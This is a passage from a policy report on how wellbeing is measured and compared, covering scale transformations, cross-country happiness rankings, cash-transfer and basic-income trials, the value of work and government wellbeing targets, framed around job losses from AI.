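| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B seems happier, with more people at the top and fewer at the bottom. To calculate an average, researchers usually assume that happiness within each group follows a bell curve, and find the curve that fits the answers. If the boundaries between the three answers are at 0 and 1, group A has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.59. Group B has a higher average, 0.60, but also a wider spread, 0.68. Because B's curve is wider, it reaches further down. The two curves, added up from the bottom, cross at

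u* = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

where m is each group's average and s its standard deviation. In this example the crossing point is about −0.16, or the 13th percentile. The unhappiest 13% of group B are unhappier than the unhappiest 13% of group A.

The answers show only the order of people's happiness, so an analyst may stretch any part of the scale without contradicting them. Replacing each level of happiness h with −e^(−ch) keeps everyone in the same order but widens the gaps among unhappy people, and more so as c increases. Group B has the higher average when c is below about 1.75, and group A has the higher average when c is above that. Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal exists whenever two groups follow curves of this type with different spreads, and in large samples the estimated spreads are almost never equal. They also point out that choosing a scale can be read as choosing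 a social welfare function. Widening the gaps at the bottom has the same effect as giving extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do.

Bond and Lang (2018) also ranked 59 countries by their answers to a four-option happiness question. They then stretched the top of the scale until happiness in the average country was as unequal as wealth is in the United States, and did the same with the bottom.

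| Country | Rank with the top stretched | Rank with a bell curve | Rank with the bottom stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1 | 5 | 59 |
| Mexico | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Uzbekistan | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Sweden | 24 | 12 | 5 |
| United States | 26 | 21 | 17 |

Nigeria moves from first to last in the ranking when the steps on the answer scale are assumed to be spaced differently, even though no one's answers change. The proof that rankings can depend on this assumption is sound, so no ranking of averages can be called a plain fact. Whether this matters in practice depends on how unevenly people actually space the steps when they answer.

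### Replies to Bond and Lang

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied directly in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, and their later work gives a simple test. If one group has a larger share of people above every boundary on the scale, no renumbering of the answers can put the other group ahead. Group B passes this test in the example above, since 28% of its members are above the upper boundary, compared with 20% of the other group, and 81% are above the lower boundary, compared with 80%. The reversal comes entirely from assumptions about how people are spread within each answer. Depending on such assumptions is a serious problem when a scale has three answers, but a much smaller one when it has eleven.

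Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how uneven the steps between life ratings are. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to arrange eleven sliders on a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed. On an index of unevenness from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (a single step covers the whole distance), the average was about 0.17. About 36% of respondents whose answers passed the quality checks said they had meant the steps to be equal, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5.

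As a check, Kaiser and Lepinteur had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then give it in ordinary units. The steps between ratings were similarly even, with an index of about 0.14. Earlier research also supports even steps, since people's likelihood of leaving a job or home rises almost linearly as their rating of it falls.

Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. If any stretching of the response scale is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise life satisfaction would seem to lower it. If the stretching is as mild as in people's real scale use, about 25% can change sign, and almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant to begin with can. The sizes of the estimates are much less reliable than their signs. For example, the extra income needed to make up for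 being unemployed varies a great deal even under mild stretching.

This is a good defence of research into what makes lives better or worse, but only a limited one of international rankings. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether the steps between scores are equal, not whether a Nigerian's 7 means the same as a Swede's, and their respondents lived in two rich English-speaking countries. Comparing medians also gets around Bond and Lang's proof, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. But a median doesn't show how badly off the people at the bottom are, which policymakers often most need to know.

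### Do the questions mean the same thing?

Psychologists test comparability by asking several questions about the same thing, such as satisfaction, and checking whether the answers fit together in the same way in each group. They call this measurement invariance. The weakest form requires the questions to form a single cluster in every group. A stronger form requires each question to be as closely tied to satisfaction in one group as in another. Comparing averages requires a still stronger form, scalar invariance, in which equally satisfied people give the same average answer to each question wherever they live.

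Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, tested the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a standard five-question survey, in 65 nations and 40 languages. They concluded that it largely measures the same single thing regardless of nation, language, gender or age. However, a 2017 review by Scott Emerson and co-authors found that the scale supported comparisons of averages between men and women but not between cultures. Careful translation may not fully solve this problem. *Effect of cognitive pretests on measurement invariance and reliability* (2025) reports that testing questions on refugees beforehand made the relationships among answers more similar across languages, but had mixed effects on scalar invariance, which is needed to compare averages.

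Passing even the strictest test wouldn't prove that averages are comparable, because the test only detects questions that behave differently from the others. If people in one country added a point to all five answers out of politeness, the country would still pass the test and would look more satisfied than it is. The test also can't be applied to a single question, such as the ladder question used in the best-known world rankings.

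According to the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, people choosing a number have to decide which parts of life to consider, rank the lives they might have had, and match their own place in that ranking to a number. For *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, researchers held long interviews in which they asked 100 British residents to explain how they chose a number. Many never used the top of the scale, and few described the steps between numbers as equal, though the slider experiment suggests that the inequality is usually small. Major shocks also seemed to change what the numbers meant to people.

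That last finding matters most for judging the effects of a disruptive technology. Lorna's rating fell from 7 to 5 after she lost her job. If hardship has lowered her idea of a 5, her life has got worse by more than two points. If her rating returns to 7 in a few years, she may really have adapted or she may have come to expect less, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Some respondents simplify life satisfaction questions by using only a few round answers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this, and that ignoring it has led researchers to underestimate how much both contribute to life satisfaction.

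### Do the rankings favour Western countries?

Nordic countries regularly lead the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by their answers to the ladder question in Gallup's world poll. Critics suspect that the question suits Western respondents better, and people in richer Western countries tend to describe a higher level of satisfaction as ideal. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) checks whether the ranking holds when the question or survey changes, comparing the ladder with a question about life satisfaction in three large international surveys. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that two rankings were identical.

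| Comparison | Correlation between country rankings |
|---|---|
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both in the Gallup World Poll | 0.92 |
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.59 |
| Ladder in Gallup and in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.80 |
| Life satisfaction in the World Values Survey and in Gallup | 0.69 |
| Life satisfaction in the World Values Survey and in the Global Flourishing Study | 0.56 |

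These figures have no simple explanation. Life-satisfaction rankings differ widely between surveys, which shouldn't happen if the only problem were that the two questions measured different things. African countries, for example, scored 1.8 points higher on average in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's poll on nearly the same question. Changes over time don't explain these differences either, since Gallup's rankings barely move from year to year.

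The same person can also give very different answers to the two questions. In the Global Flourishing Study, Egypt is near the top for life satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder, and 14% of Egyptians chose step 5 on the ladder but rated their satisfaction 10. Among Tanzanians who answered 0 on the ladder, the most common satisfaction score was also 0, but nearly half as many people gave a 10 as gave a 0.

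The differences between the two surveys fit the critics' suspicion. Canada and the United States have almost the same average on Gallup's ladder as on the satisfaction question in the World Values Survey. Bangladesh scores 3.1 points lower on the ladder, and Latin American, African and South Asian countries as a group at least 1.7 points lower. The countries that lead the Gallup ranking don't lead the World Values Survey ranking. But these differences can't show which survey is more accurate. The ladder may understate how well Bangladeshis live, or the satisfaction question may overstate it, and the study finds no specific fault in either.

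The same study's results are much more reassuring about which circumstances go with a good life. It estimates how 15 characteristics, including income, unemployment and marriage, relate to people's answers to each question in 22 countries. The two estimates disagree strongly in only one of the 330 pairs, for gender in Tanzania. Even in Egypt, where the two averages are far apart, broadly the same circumstances go with higher scores on both questions.

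### Equivalent income

Some economists would compare people by what they would give up rather than by rating scales, so that it doesn't matter how generously each person rates their life. A person's equivalent income is the income at which they would find life in some reference condition, such as full health, exactly as good as their present life. Suppose Ana earns $10,000 a year and has constant back pain, and would give up at most $4,000 a year to be rid of it. Her equivalent income is $6,000. Ben earns $8,000 and is healthy, so his equivalent income is $8,000, and he counts as better off than Ana although he earns less.

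The method gives a single answer about Lorna, whose days improved while her plans collapsed. The reference condition here is daytime work and living with her children. If she would have accepted $1,500 a year less to have both while she worked at the call centre, her equivalent income then was $4,500. Now that she has both, her equivalent income is the same as her actual income, $3,000. She is worse off by $1,500, which is half the fall in her pay. Fleurbaey, the best-known defender of this approach, values it because the trade-off comes from her own priorities and not from an official's list.

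A weakness of equivalent income is that the choice of reference condition can change who counts as worse off. Suppose Carla and Dan each earn $10,000 and have the same moderate illness, but Carla minds illness more. She would give up $5,000 for full health and Dan would give up $2,000, so their equivalent incomes are $5,000 and $8,000, and Carla counts as worse off. If the reference is severe illness instead, Carla would need an income of $18,000 a year to accept it and Dan only $12,000, so Carla counts as better off, even though neither person has changed. Full health is a natural reference, but there is no obvious one for climate, religion or the language spoken at school.

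Equivalent income also treats two people in the reference condition with the same income as equally well off, even if one is cheerful and the other miserable. Robbins would have recognised this as an ethical choice. The method still requires researchers to find out how much income people would give up to reach the reference condition. If asked directly, respondents find it hard to answer honestly about sums they have never had. Researchers can instead estimate the trade-off from life-satisfaction surveys, but those estimates are ratios, such as the value of health in terms of income, which Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be fragile.

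### Comparisons that policy can rely on

Very large differences in wellbeing remain even if we accept nearly all of these doubts. Average life evaluations in the Nordic countries and Afghanistan differ by more than five points, much more than the 3.1 points by which Bangladesh's score varies with the question and survey. Sen's method leads to a similar conclusion about very unequal gains. For example, a richer person might give up 5% of their income to raise another person's from $1,000 to $40,000. To deny that this does good overall, a sceptic would have to believe that one unit of the richer person's wellbeing is worth more than 70 units of the poorer person's.

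Wellbeing scores can also be compared fairly safely in trials within one country. If researchers choose at random which villages receive an AI tutor, both groups should contain the same mix of people who rate their lives strictly and generously, so a clear difference in average scores probably reflects a difference in people's lives. The exception is when the programme changes how people rate their lives. For example, pupils who learn how others live may rate their own lives lower even though they are better off.

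Small gaps between countries' wellbeing scores are a poor basis for dividing money. A fund that gave most to the countries with the lowest scores would rank Egypt among the neediest countries in the Global Flourishing Study if it used the ladder, but among the least needy if it used life satisfaction. Measures of income, child mortality and access to clean water also contain errors, but they don't depend on how generously people rate their lives.

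Adding up points gained in different countries is risky too, because a point may not represent the same improvement everywhere. In the example of countries A and B, an equal gain in wellbeing raised the score by two points in A and one in B. A fund that wanted the most points per dollar would send all its money to A. Before choosing between projects in two countries, the fund could compare them twice, doubling the points from one project the first time and from the other the second. If the same project gains more points per dollar both times, the choice is reasonably safe. Otherwise, the fund needs some other reason to choose.

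## What money, public services and work do for wellbeing

Economists have run dozens of randomised trials of cash payments but fewer of public services. Trials that compare a job with the same amount of money are rare, although AI may force governments to choose between providing jobs and paying cash.

### Cash in poorer countries

*A systematic review and meta analysis of the impact of cash transfers* pooled 45 studies covering 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, recipients scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on happiness and life satisfaction and 0.07 higher on mental health. A standard deviation on a 0 to 10 scale is typically about 2 points, so the gain in happiness and life satisfaction is roughly a quarter of a point. Larger transfers had larger effects, especially when they were large relative to what people had before.

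In an earlier version of the review, McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2021) found that the average effect on people who received no money was close to zero. Giving money to some villagers could still make others feel poorer, and non-recipients became worse off in two studies. McGuire and colleagues also found too little research on what happens after five years.

*Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) found that households spend more of regular payments and invest more of lump sums. The latest version of the review covers 115 studies of 72 programmes, according to *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026). Psychological wellbeing and income rose, and people worked more, which is evidence against the common fear that cash makes poor people idle.

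### Basic income in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly is running the largest trial of a basic income, in which every adult in a village receives money. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 295 villages in rural Kenya into four groups. One hundred villages received nothing, and each of the others received one of the payments in the table. The researchers surveyed households about two years after payments began, when all three paid groups had received similar amounts.

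| | $0.75 a day for 12 years | $0.75 a day for 2 years | About $500 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| Change on the ladder (average without payments: 4.39) | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Change in share of people with signs of depression (47% without payments) | −8 points | −7 points | −4 points |
| Change in the net revenue of village businesses and farms | +52% | +27% | +65% |

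The promise of ten more years of money encouraged people to build businesses but made no visible difference to their ladder scores. Depression fell least among people who received a lump sum. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because they had put their money into risky investments and knew that no more was coming. Puzzlingly, people promised 12 years of money felt slightly less in control of their lives, though the evidence for this is weak.

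Households did not work less overall. They did less paid work for others and more for themselves, and local wages rose. The trial could not measure prices precisely, but a separate study in the same region found inflation of only 0.1% from transfers worth 15% of local output. (Two of the five researchers on the basic income trial are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

The payments average about $130 a year per villager, counting children, who receive nothing. A global dividend of 1% of world output would provide a similar amount, $145, so the trial is a fair guide to what such a dividend might do at first for poor rural families. It might move adults up the ladder by about a fifth of a step, a real improvement but tiny compared with the gap of more than five steps between Afghanistan and the Nordic countries.

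A larger programme is under way in Malawi, where GiveDirectly is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly a year's output per person. The economist Dennis Egger estimates from earlier programmes that each dollar leads to about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months (Knight, 2026, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*). Long-term evidence is scarcer. GiveDirectly reports early results from its longest follow-up in Kenya, in which recipients spend about 12% more than similar households, but the full ten-year results are still to come.

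### Cash in the United States

OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, organised a trial of a much larger payment. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large improvements in stress and mental health in the first year, but none by the second. Over the full three years, they can rule out an average gain in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, less than half the average gain in poorer countries. Physical health did not improve either, and the results overall were worse than experts had predicted.

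The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that the pandemic, rising food prices and the end of other aid programmes caused the fading. But the comparison group faced the same conditions, so they could explain the fading only if they made the extra money less useful. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs, recipients' spending rose by at least $310 a month and their savings grew, but they also borrowed more. OpenResearch says that recipients gained more freedom to make their own decisions, but that cash alone could not solve problems such as chronic illness or a lack of childcare.

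Smaller American trials have had mixed results. In Stockton, California, 131 people received $500 a month for two years, and *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* reports less mental distress among them than in the comparison group. For *How effective is more money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues studied 5,243 Americans in poverty and gave some of them a single payment of $500 or $2,000. They found no improvement in psychological wellbeing over the next 15 weeks. Their best explanation is that getting some money, but not enough, reminded people of needs they still couldn't meet.

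The contrast between the Kenyan and American results fits the logarithmic function poorly. The Kenyan payments were worth between 11% and 15% of what comparable villages spent, while OpenResearch's payments added about 40% to the average recipient's household income. With η = 1, the Americans should have gained more in wellbeing than the Kenyans. A higher η would fit the results better.

Another possibility is that questions about mental health miss some of the effects of money. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, but the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. This can't explain the whole contrast, because depression fell in Kenya too.

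### A job compared with the same money

People who lose their jobs to AI may be worse off even if a dividend replaces their wages. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared paid work with cash alone among 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal work. For eight weeks, one group received about $5.30 a week for answering a short weekly survey. Another group received the same amount on average for a part-time job walking around the neighbourhood and recording what people were doing. A comparison group received $0.60 a week for the survey.

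The job raised an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. In the camps, 78% of participants were depressed at the start, and people with the job were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. When the eight weeks ended, about seven in ten workers were willing to work another week without pay, and more than half turned down $2.50 for a short survey so that they could work that week.

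The job helped men most. Men who worked felt more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash felt less so. Women felt more valuable with either the job or the cash, and both strengthened their belief that they should have a say in household decisions. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that relief from boredom or extra company explained the benefit, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate these causes.

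Life satisfaction is the exception to this pattern, because it rose with cash as well as with work. A government that judged the two programmes only by life satisfaction would see no clear reason to pay for the job, but would see a strong one if it also measured depression.

The way people receive money may also matter. For *'Seen', 'Respected' and 'Empowered'*, Mathur (2026) spent two years studying a basic income pilot in South Indian slums. Recipients described more recognition and stronger relationships, and Mathur concludes that the explanation that came with the money was an important part of this. A dividend that people see as their rightful share may therefore do less damage to self-respect than one they see as charity. But the study had no group with jobs, so it can't show whether such a dividend would match paid work.

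### When other people are out of work too

The harm from unemployment depends partly on what people nearby think of it. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed British men were less distressed if unemployment was higher in their region, or if their partner was also out of work. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive compared Swiss communities by how they had voted in a 1997 referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. Where more voters had favoured the cut, unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives and found work faster. These communities may have differed in other ways, but this is what one would expect if disapproval makes unemployed people less satisfied.

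Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job.

This gives some hope for a future in which AI does most of the work. If nobody expected a healthy 40-year-old to have a job, being without one might feel more like retirement. But the Rohingya experiment is a reason not to rely on that. Only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month, so being out of work was normal, yet a small job helped a great deal. The change might also take decades, and the first people to lose their jobs would live among neighbours who still had theirs.

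Public jobs could fill the gap, but the refugees' job had a purpose because the researchers told them that aid groups would use the information. Workers who knew that software could do their task better might not get the same benefit. Lorna lost her wage but runs a shop, so she still has work that her family depends on. Many Kenyans also moved from wage work to running a business, but they did so by choice and with money to invest, while Lorna did so because she had lost half her income.

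Her better days and lower ladder score also match earlier research. In 2010 Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs but enjoyed their days about as much, because they spent fewer hours on unpleasant activities.

### Health care, water and schools

Most trials of public services measure illness or test scores rather than how people rate their lives. One of the best exceptions comes from Oregon, which in 2008 had too few places in its public health insurance programme and allocated them by lottery. After about a year, adults who gained insurance were roughly a third more likely to describe themselves as happy. A second survey about two years after the lottery found much less depression but no clear difference in happiness. The benefit probably came from less worry about medical bills as well as from treatment.

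Services can improve lives in ways that income figures don't measure. Florencia Devoto and colleagues helped families in Tangier, Morocco, get piped water at home. The families didn't become healthier or richer, but they spent less time fetching water, quarrelled less with their neighbours and reported better lives. In Mexico, Matias Cattaneo and colleagues found that when the government replaced dirt floors with cement, young children had fewer parasites and their mothers were less depressed and more satisfied with their lives.

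There is less evidence on schooling. Philip Oreopoulos found in 2007 that people required by law to stay in school longer were less likely to be unhappy as adults. His research covers rich countries, where the extra year came at the end of a long education, so it is weak evidence about how learning to read affects a girl in Malawi.

People may also get used to improvements. Sebastian Galiani and colleagues studied slum families in Latin America who received better houses, and found that about 60% of the initial gain in life satisfaction disappeared within roughly eight months. The houses were still as dry and warm as when the families received them, so someone who measures wellbeing by health or capabilities would say the families had lost nothing.

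Life satisfaction surveys also fail to count deaths. A vaccine that saves a thousand children may leave a country's average life satisfaction unchanged, because the average includes only the living. The weak evidence on life evaluation is therefore a poor argument for choosing cash over clinics. Miller and colleagues similarly conclude from the American trial that cash may do more for people's general welfare, but that governments that want to improve health should probably fund health programmes. Other kinds of help are just as hard to compare. *What is the best way to tackle poverty in Ethiopia?* (Tanis, 2026) reports that cash helped, while the effect of therapy was less clear.

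### The Easterlin dispute

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that countries didn't seem to become happier as they grew richer. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole were no happier in 1970 than in the late 1940s, although average income had risen a great deal. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed it in 2008. Using data from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries rate their lives higher, and that ratings rise with income about as steeply between countries as within them. They also found that satisfaction had risen in most of the European countries with long records, and argued that changes in survey questions had hidden a rise in Japan. Angus Deaton's estimate from the same year implies that each doubling of national income goes with a rise of a little over half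 a step on the ladder.

Easterlin replied that comparing countries at one moment can't show how growth affects any of them. He accepted that satisfaction rises in booms and falls in recessions, but he and his co-authors found that faster growth did not bring a larger rise in happiness in dozens of countries followed for ten years or more. In China, his most striking case, consumption per person roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, which by Deaton's estimate should have raised life satisfaction by more than a full step. Instead, life satisfaction fell for about a decade and then only partly recovered, with the largest losses among the poorest third of the population. Easterlin and his colleagues blamed mass layoffs at state companies and the loss of the pensions and health care that came with those jobs.

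China's economy grew at a historic rate while many of its people came to rate their lives lower. The apparent causes were job losses and weaker protection, which people also fear from AI. The extra income may still have helped, since people might have been even less satisfied without it.

### Compared with whom?

Relative income is a common explanation for the paradox. If people judge their own income against other people's, growth that lifts everyone equally will do less for each of them than a private raise would. Suppose a person's life evaluation follows this formula, with weights chosen only for illustration:

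score = constant + 0.8 × log(own income) − 0.5 × log(others' income)

Someone whose income doubles while everyone else's stays the same gains 0.55 points. If all incomes double, each person gains 0.21 points. If everyone else's income doubles while one person's stays the same, that person loses 0.35 points.

People in rich countries seem to compare their incomes with other people's. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans were less happy than others with the same income if their neighbours earned more. In 2001 Norwegian newspapers put everyone's tax records online, so that anyone could look up a colleague's income. Ricardo Perez-Truglia estimated that this widened the gap in life satisfaction between richer and poorer Norwegians by 21%, although publishing the records did not change anyone's income.

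In very poor places, the evidence is mixed on whether people mind their neighbours getting richer. Martin Ravallion and Michael Lokshin found that most people in Malawi did not, though some of the better-off did. A poor family may benefit from a richer neighbour who can lend money or offer work. In Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues found that people became less satisfied with life when their neighbours received large transfers, although the effect faded and did not appear in measures of stress or depression. Paying everyone in a village, as the basic income trial does, avoids this problem within it.

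Much less is known about comparisons with foreigners, which could matter more if AI's profits collect in a few countries. In the earlier case, AI doubles incomes in rich countries while a poor person's income rises from $1,000 to $1,500. The formula gives her a gain of 0.12 points if she compares herself only with neighbours whose incomes also rose by half, but a loss of 0.02 points if she compares herself only with people in rich countries. Deaton suspected that people use something like a worldwide standard when they answer the ladder question, because scores follow national income so closely. A villager in Togo, for example, may know enough about life in Denmark to place herself near the bottom of the ladder.

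Policymakers have to decide whether to count the wellbeing people lose when others grow richer than them. A utilitarian who adds up life evaluations would include these losses. John Harsanyi, though a utilitarian himself, wanted to leave out envy and spite, because sympathy for a person doesn't require support for their hostility to others. But lower relative income can also harm people who feel no envy. When the neighbours grow richer, rents rise, and a family may have to move.

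### From small trials to a changed economy

The Kenyan payments came from foreign donors, so no Kenyan paid higher taxes for them. A permanent global dividend would need someone to give up the money, and the trials did not measure how that would affect the people who pay.

Wages are a bigger obstacle to applying the Kenyan results to an AI dividend. In Kenya wages rose, partly because recipients left paid work while their neighbours' spending created more of it. The transfers also came on top of whatever recipients already earned. If AI were reducing demand for labour, a dividend might only replace lost wages, and the gains in the trial would measure how much harm it prevented. A village where everyone has lost income can also support fewer new shops.

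Inflation might not stay low either if a whole country received payments. When spending rose in the Kenyan villages, they could bring in more goods from elsewhere. A whole country would have to import more or use AI to make more at home, and neither would add land. In the trial, people in the villages that received money valued their land far more highly than before, and building work could not explain all of the increase. Higher land values benefit owners but hurt people who rent or hope to buy.

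Some effects of payments could be better on a large scale. A payment that everyone receives carries less stigma, and a permanent one lets people plan. Yet Banerjee and colleagues know of only two evaluations of truly universal payments, in Alaska and Iran, and neither evaluation focused mainly on wellbeing.

East Germany after 1990 comes closer to the combination that AI might bring. Millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, while West German taxpayers financed pensions, benefits and new infrastructure. Life satisfaction fell sharply and then recovered during the 1990s, and Paul Frijters and colleagues attributed more than a third of the rise to higher household incomes. Unemployed East Germans remained much less satisfied than those with jobs. But East Germans had also gained political freedom and the right to move west, where there was work, whereas Lorna has no right to move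 to Ohio.

Researchers cannot ethically take away thousands of jobs at random to test whether a dividend makes up for losing them, so the evidence will have to come from places where jobs disappear anyway. The Philippine government could start now by surveying call-centre workers about their days, their health and their lives as a whole, since a survey that began after the layoffs would have no baseline.

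## What happens when governments make wellbeing a target

Officials learn from surveys how people are doing, but nobody has to act on the answers. Some governments have gone further and made wellbeing an official aim. Britain puts a price on life satisfaction and includes it in cost-benefit calculations. New Zealand required its finance minister to set wellbeing objectives for the budget, and Bhutan built its own index and scored draft policies for their effect on happiness.

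### A price for life satisfaction

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Five people who each gain 0.2 points for a year gain one WELLBY between them. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The low end is meant to match the official value of a year in good health, and the high end comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*.

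Officials can use the WELLBY to value effects that have no good market price. For example, the guidance includes an estimate that having a job adds 0.46 points of life satisfaction on top of the effect of the wage. That is worth about £6,000 a year, so an official who counted only lost pay would understate the harm when AI puts someone out of work.

Suppose a fund has £2 million to spend on one of two programmes in different countries. It could pay for counselling for laid-off office workers, at £500 each, or give poor families £100 per person in cash. The figures are invented, though the gain from cash is close to the gain in the Kenyan trial.

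| | Counselling | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Country's average life satisfaction | 7 | 4 |
| People reached | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Average gain per person over one year | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Total gain | 2,400 WELLBYs | 4,000 WELLBYs |
| Cost per WELLBY | £833 | £500 |

Cash raises wellbeing scores more for the same money. The national averages don't affect the result, because the method assumes that a one-point change is worth the same to everyone. If a point represents twice as large an improvement in the richer country, because people there use the scale differently, the counselling does more good. Even then, a prioritarian would choose cash if they thought an equal improvement mattered at least 1.2 times as much to people in the poorer country.

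At £13,000 per WELLBY, the counselling would be worth £31 million and the cash £52 million. Both far exceed the £2 million cost, so the £13,000 figure does little to help the fund choose. That figure also reflects British incomes and health policy, so an international fund would do better to compare the cost per WELLBY.

The British guidance is still in force, but the government has not updated the monetary value it gives the WELLBY. HM Treasury kept the WELLBY in the February 2026 edition of the Green Book and refers officials to the 2021 guidance for its value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no update when asked in June whether she planned one. What Works Wellbeing, a research centre that helped train officials in the method, closed in April 2024. The Scottish Government has used the WELLBY to evaluate child poverty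 projects, but published cases in which it reversed a spending decision are hard to find.

### Bhutan's index

Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, introduced the idea of Gross National Happiness in the 1970s, and the 2008 constitution commits the state to promoting it. The index covers nine areas of life: living standards, health, education, psychological wellbeing, use of time, culture, community, governance and the environment. Each area has equal weight. Between them they contain 33 indicators, and for each one researchers set a level that counts as enough. A person who has enough in about two-thirds of the indicators, by weight, counts as happy. The formula is:

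index = share who are happy + (share who are not yet happy × average share of indicators in which they have enough)

In Bhutan's 2022 Gross National Happiness survey, 48.1% of people were classed as happy, and the rest had enough in about 58% of the weighted indicators on average. This made the index 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.58, or 0.78, up from 0.74 in 2010. Making happy people better off doesn't raise the index, so a government can improve its score only by helping people who aren't yet happy get what they lack.

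Bhutan also used the idea to judge policies. Its Gross National Happiness Commission scored draft policies from 1 to 4 on 22 questions, such as the likely effect on stress or inequality. Most commissioners reportedly favoured joining the World Trade Organization before they scored the proposal and opposed it afterwards. This is unusually direct evidence that a wellbeing test changed officials' minds, although it concerned trade policy rather than spending. Bhutan dissolved the commission in 2022 and moved its planning work to other offices.

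The cultural part of the index gives credit for following traditional Bhutanese etiquette, which shows how an official measure of wellbeing can favour one group. In the early 1990s, after the government had imposed national dress and etiquette on everyone, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out of Bhutan. People who leave a country drop out of its surveys, so its average wellbeing can rise when unhappy people emigrate.

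### New Zealand's wellbeing budget

New Zealand's Labour-led government presented its first wellbeing budget in 2019. It drew on more than 60 indicators of living standards, according to ANZSOG, a school of government. The five priorities were mental health, child poverty, Māori and Pacific incomes and skills, digital technology, and lower emissions, according to the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, which campaigns for this approach. Rotorua Now's *Wellbeing Budget broken down* reports that ministers had to explain in detail how their proposals would affect wellbeing.

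Spending changed under the budget, which provided NZ$1.9 billion for mental health, including $455 million to give 325,000 people access to services, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *The wellbeing budget and what it means for mental health* (2019). But a conventional budget might have funded much of the same programme, because a government inquiry had already recommended wider access to mental health care in 2018 and ministers had raised the annual allowance for new spending from $2.4 billion to $3.8 billion. *Delivering Wellbeing*, a critique by the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, found little sign of cost-benefit assessment behind the large items and few plans to find out which services worked.

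In 2020 New Zealand's Parliament required finance ministers to state wellbeing objectives and explain how those objectives had guided the budget. The Treasury also had to report regularly on the nation's wellbeing. The National-led government that took office in 2023 met the first requirement by relabelling its existing goals. The New Zealand Government's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026) states that a stronger economy, better public services and disciplined spending "are also the Government's wellbeing objectives".

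New Zealand's Parliament then repealed these duties from 1 July 2026 through the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*. The finance minister, Nicola Willis, argued that a strong economy and better public services already advance wellbeing (New Zealand National Party, *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up*, 2026). Treasury officials had advised in their *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) that the objectives added a confusing second set of priorities and that it was unclear whether they had achieved their purpose. NZCCSS (2025), a council of Christian social services, wanted to keep the objectives because it thinks improving wellbeing should underpin public spending.

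New Zealand's Child Poverty Reduction Act of 2018 has lasted better. It requires governments to set numerical targets for specific measures of child poverty, and such targets are harder to satisfy by relabelling other goals. The National-led government kept the law but made the target for material hardship easier to meet.

### The United Nations looks beyond GDP

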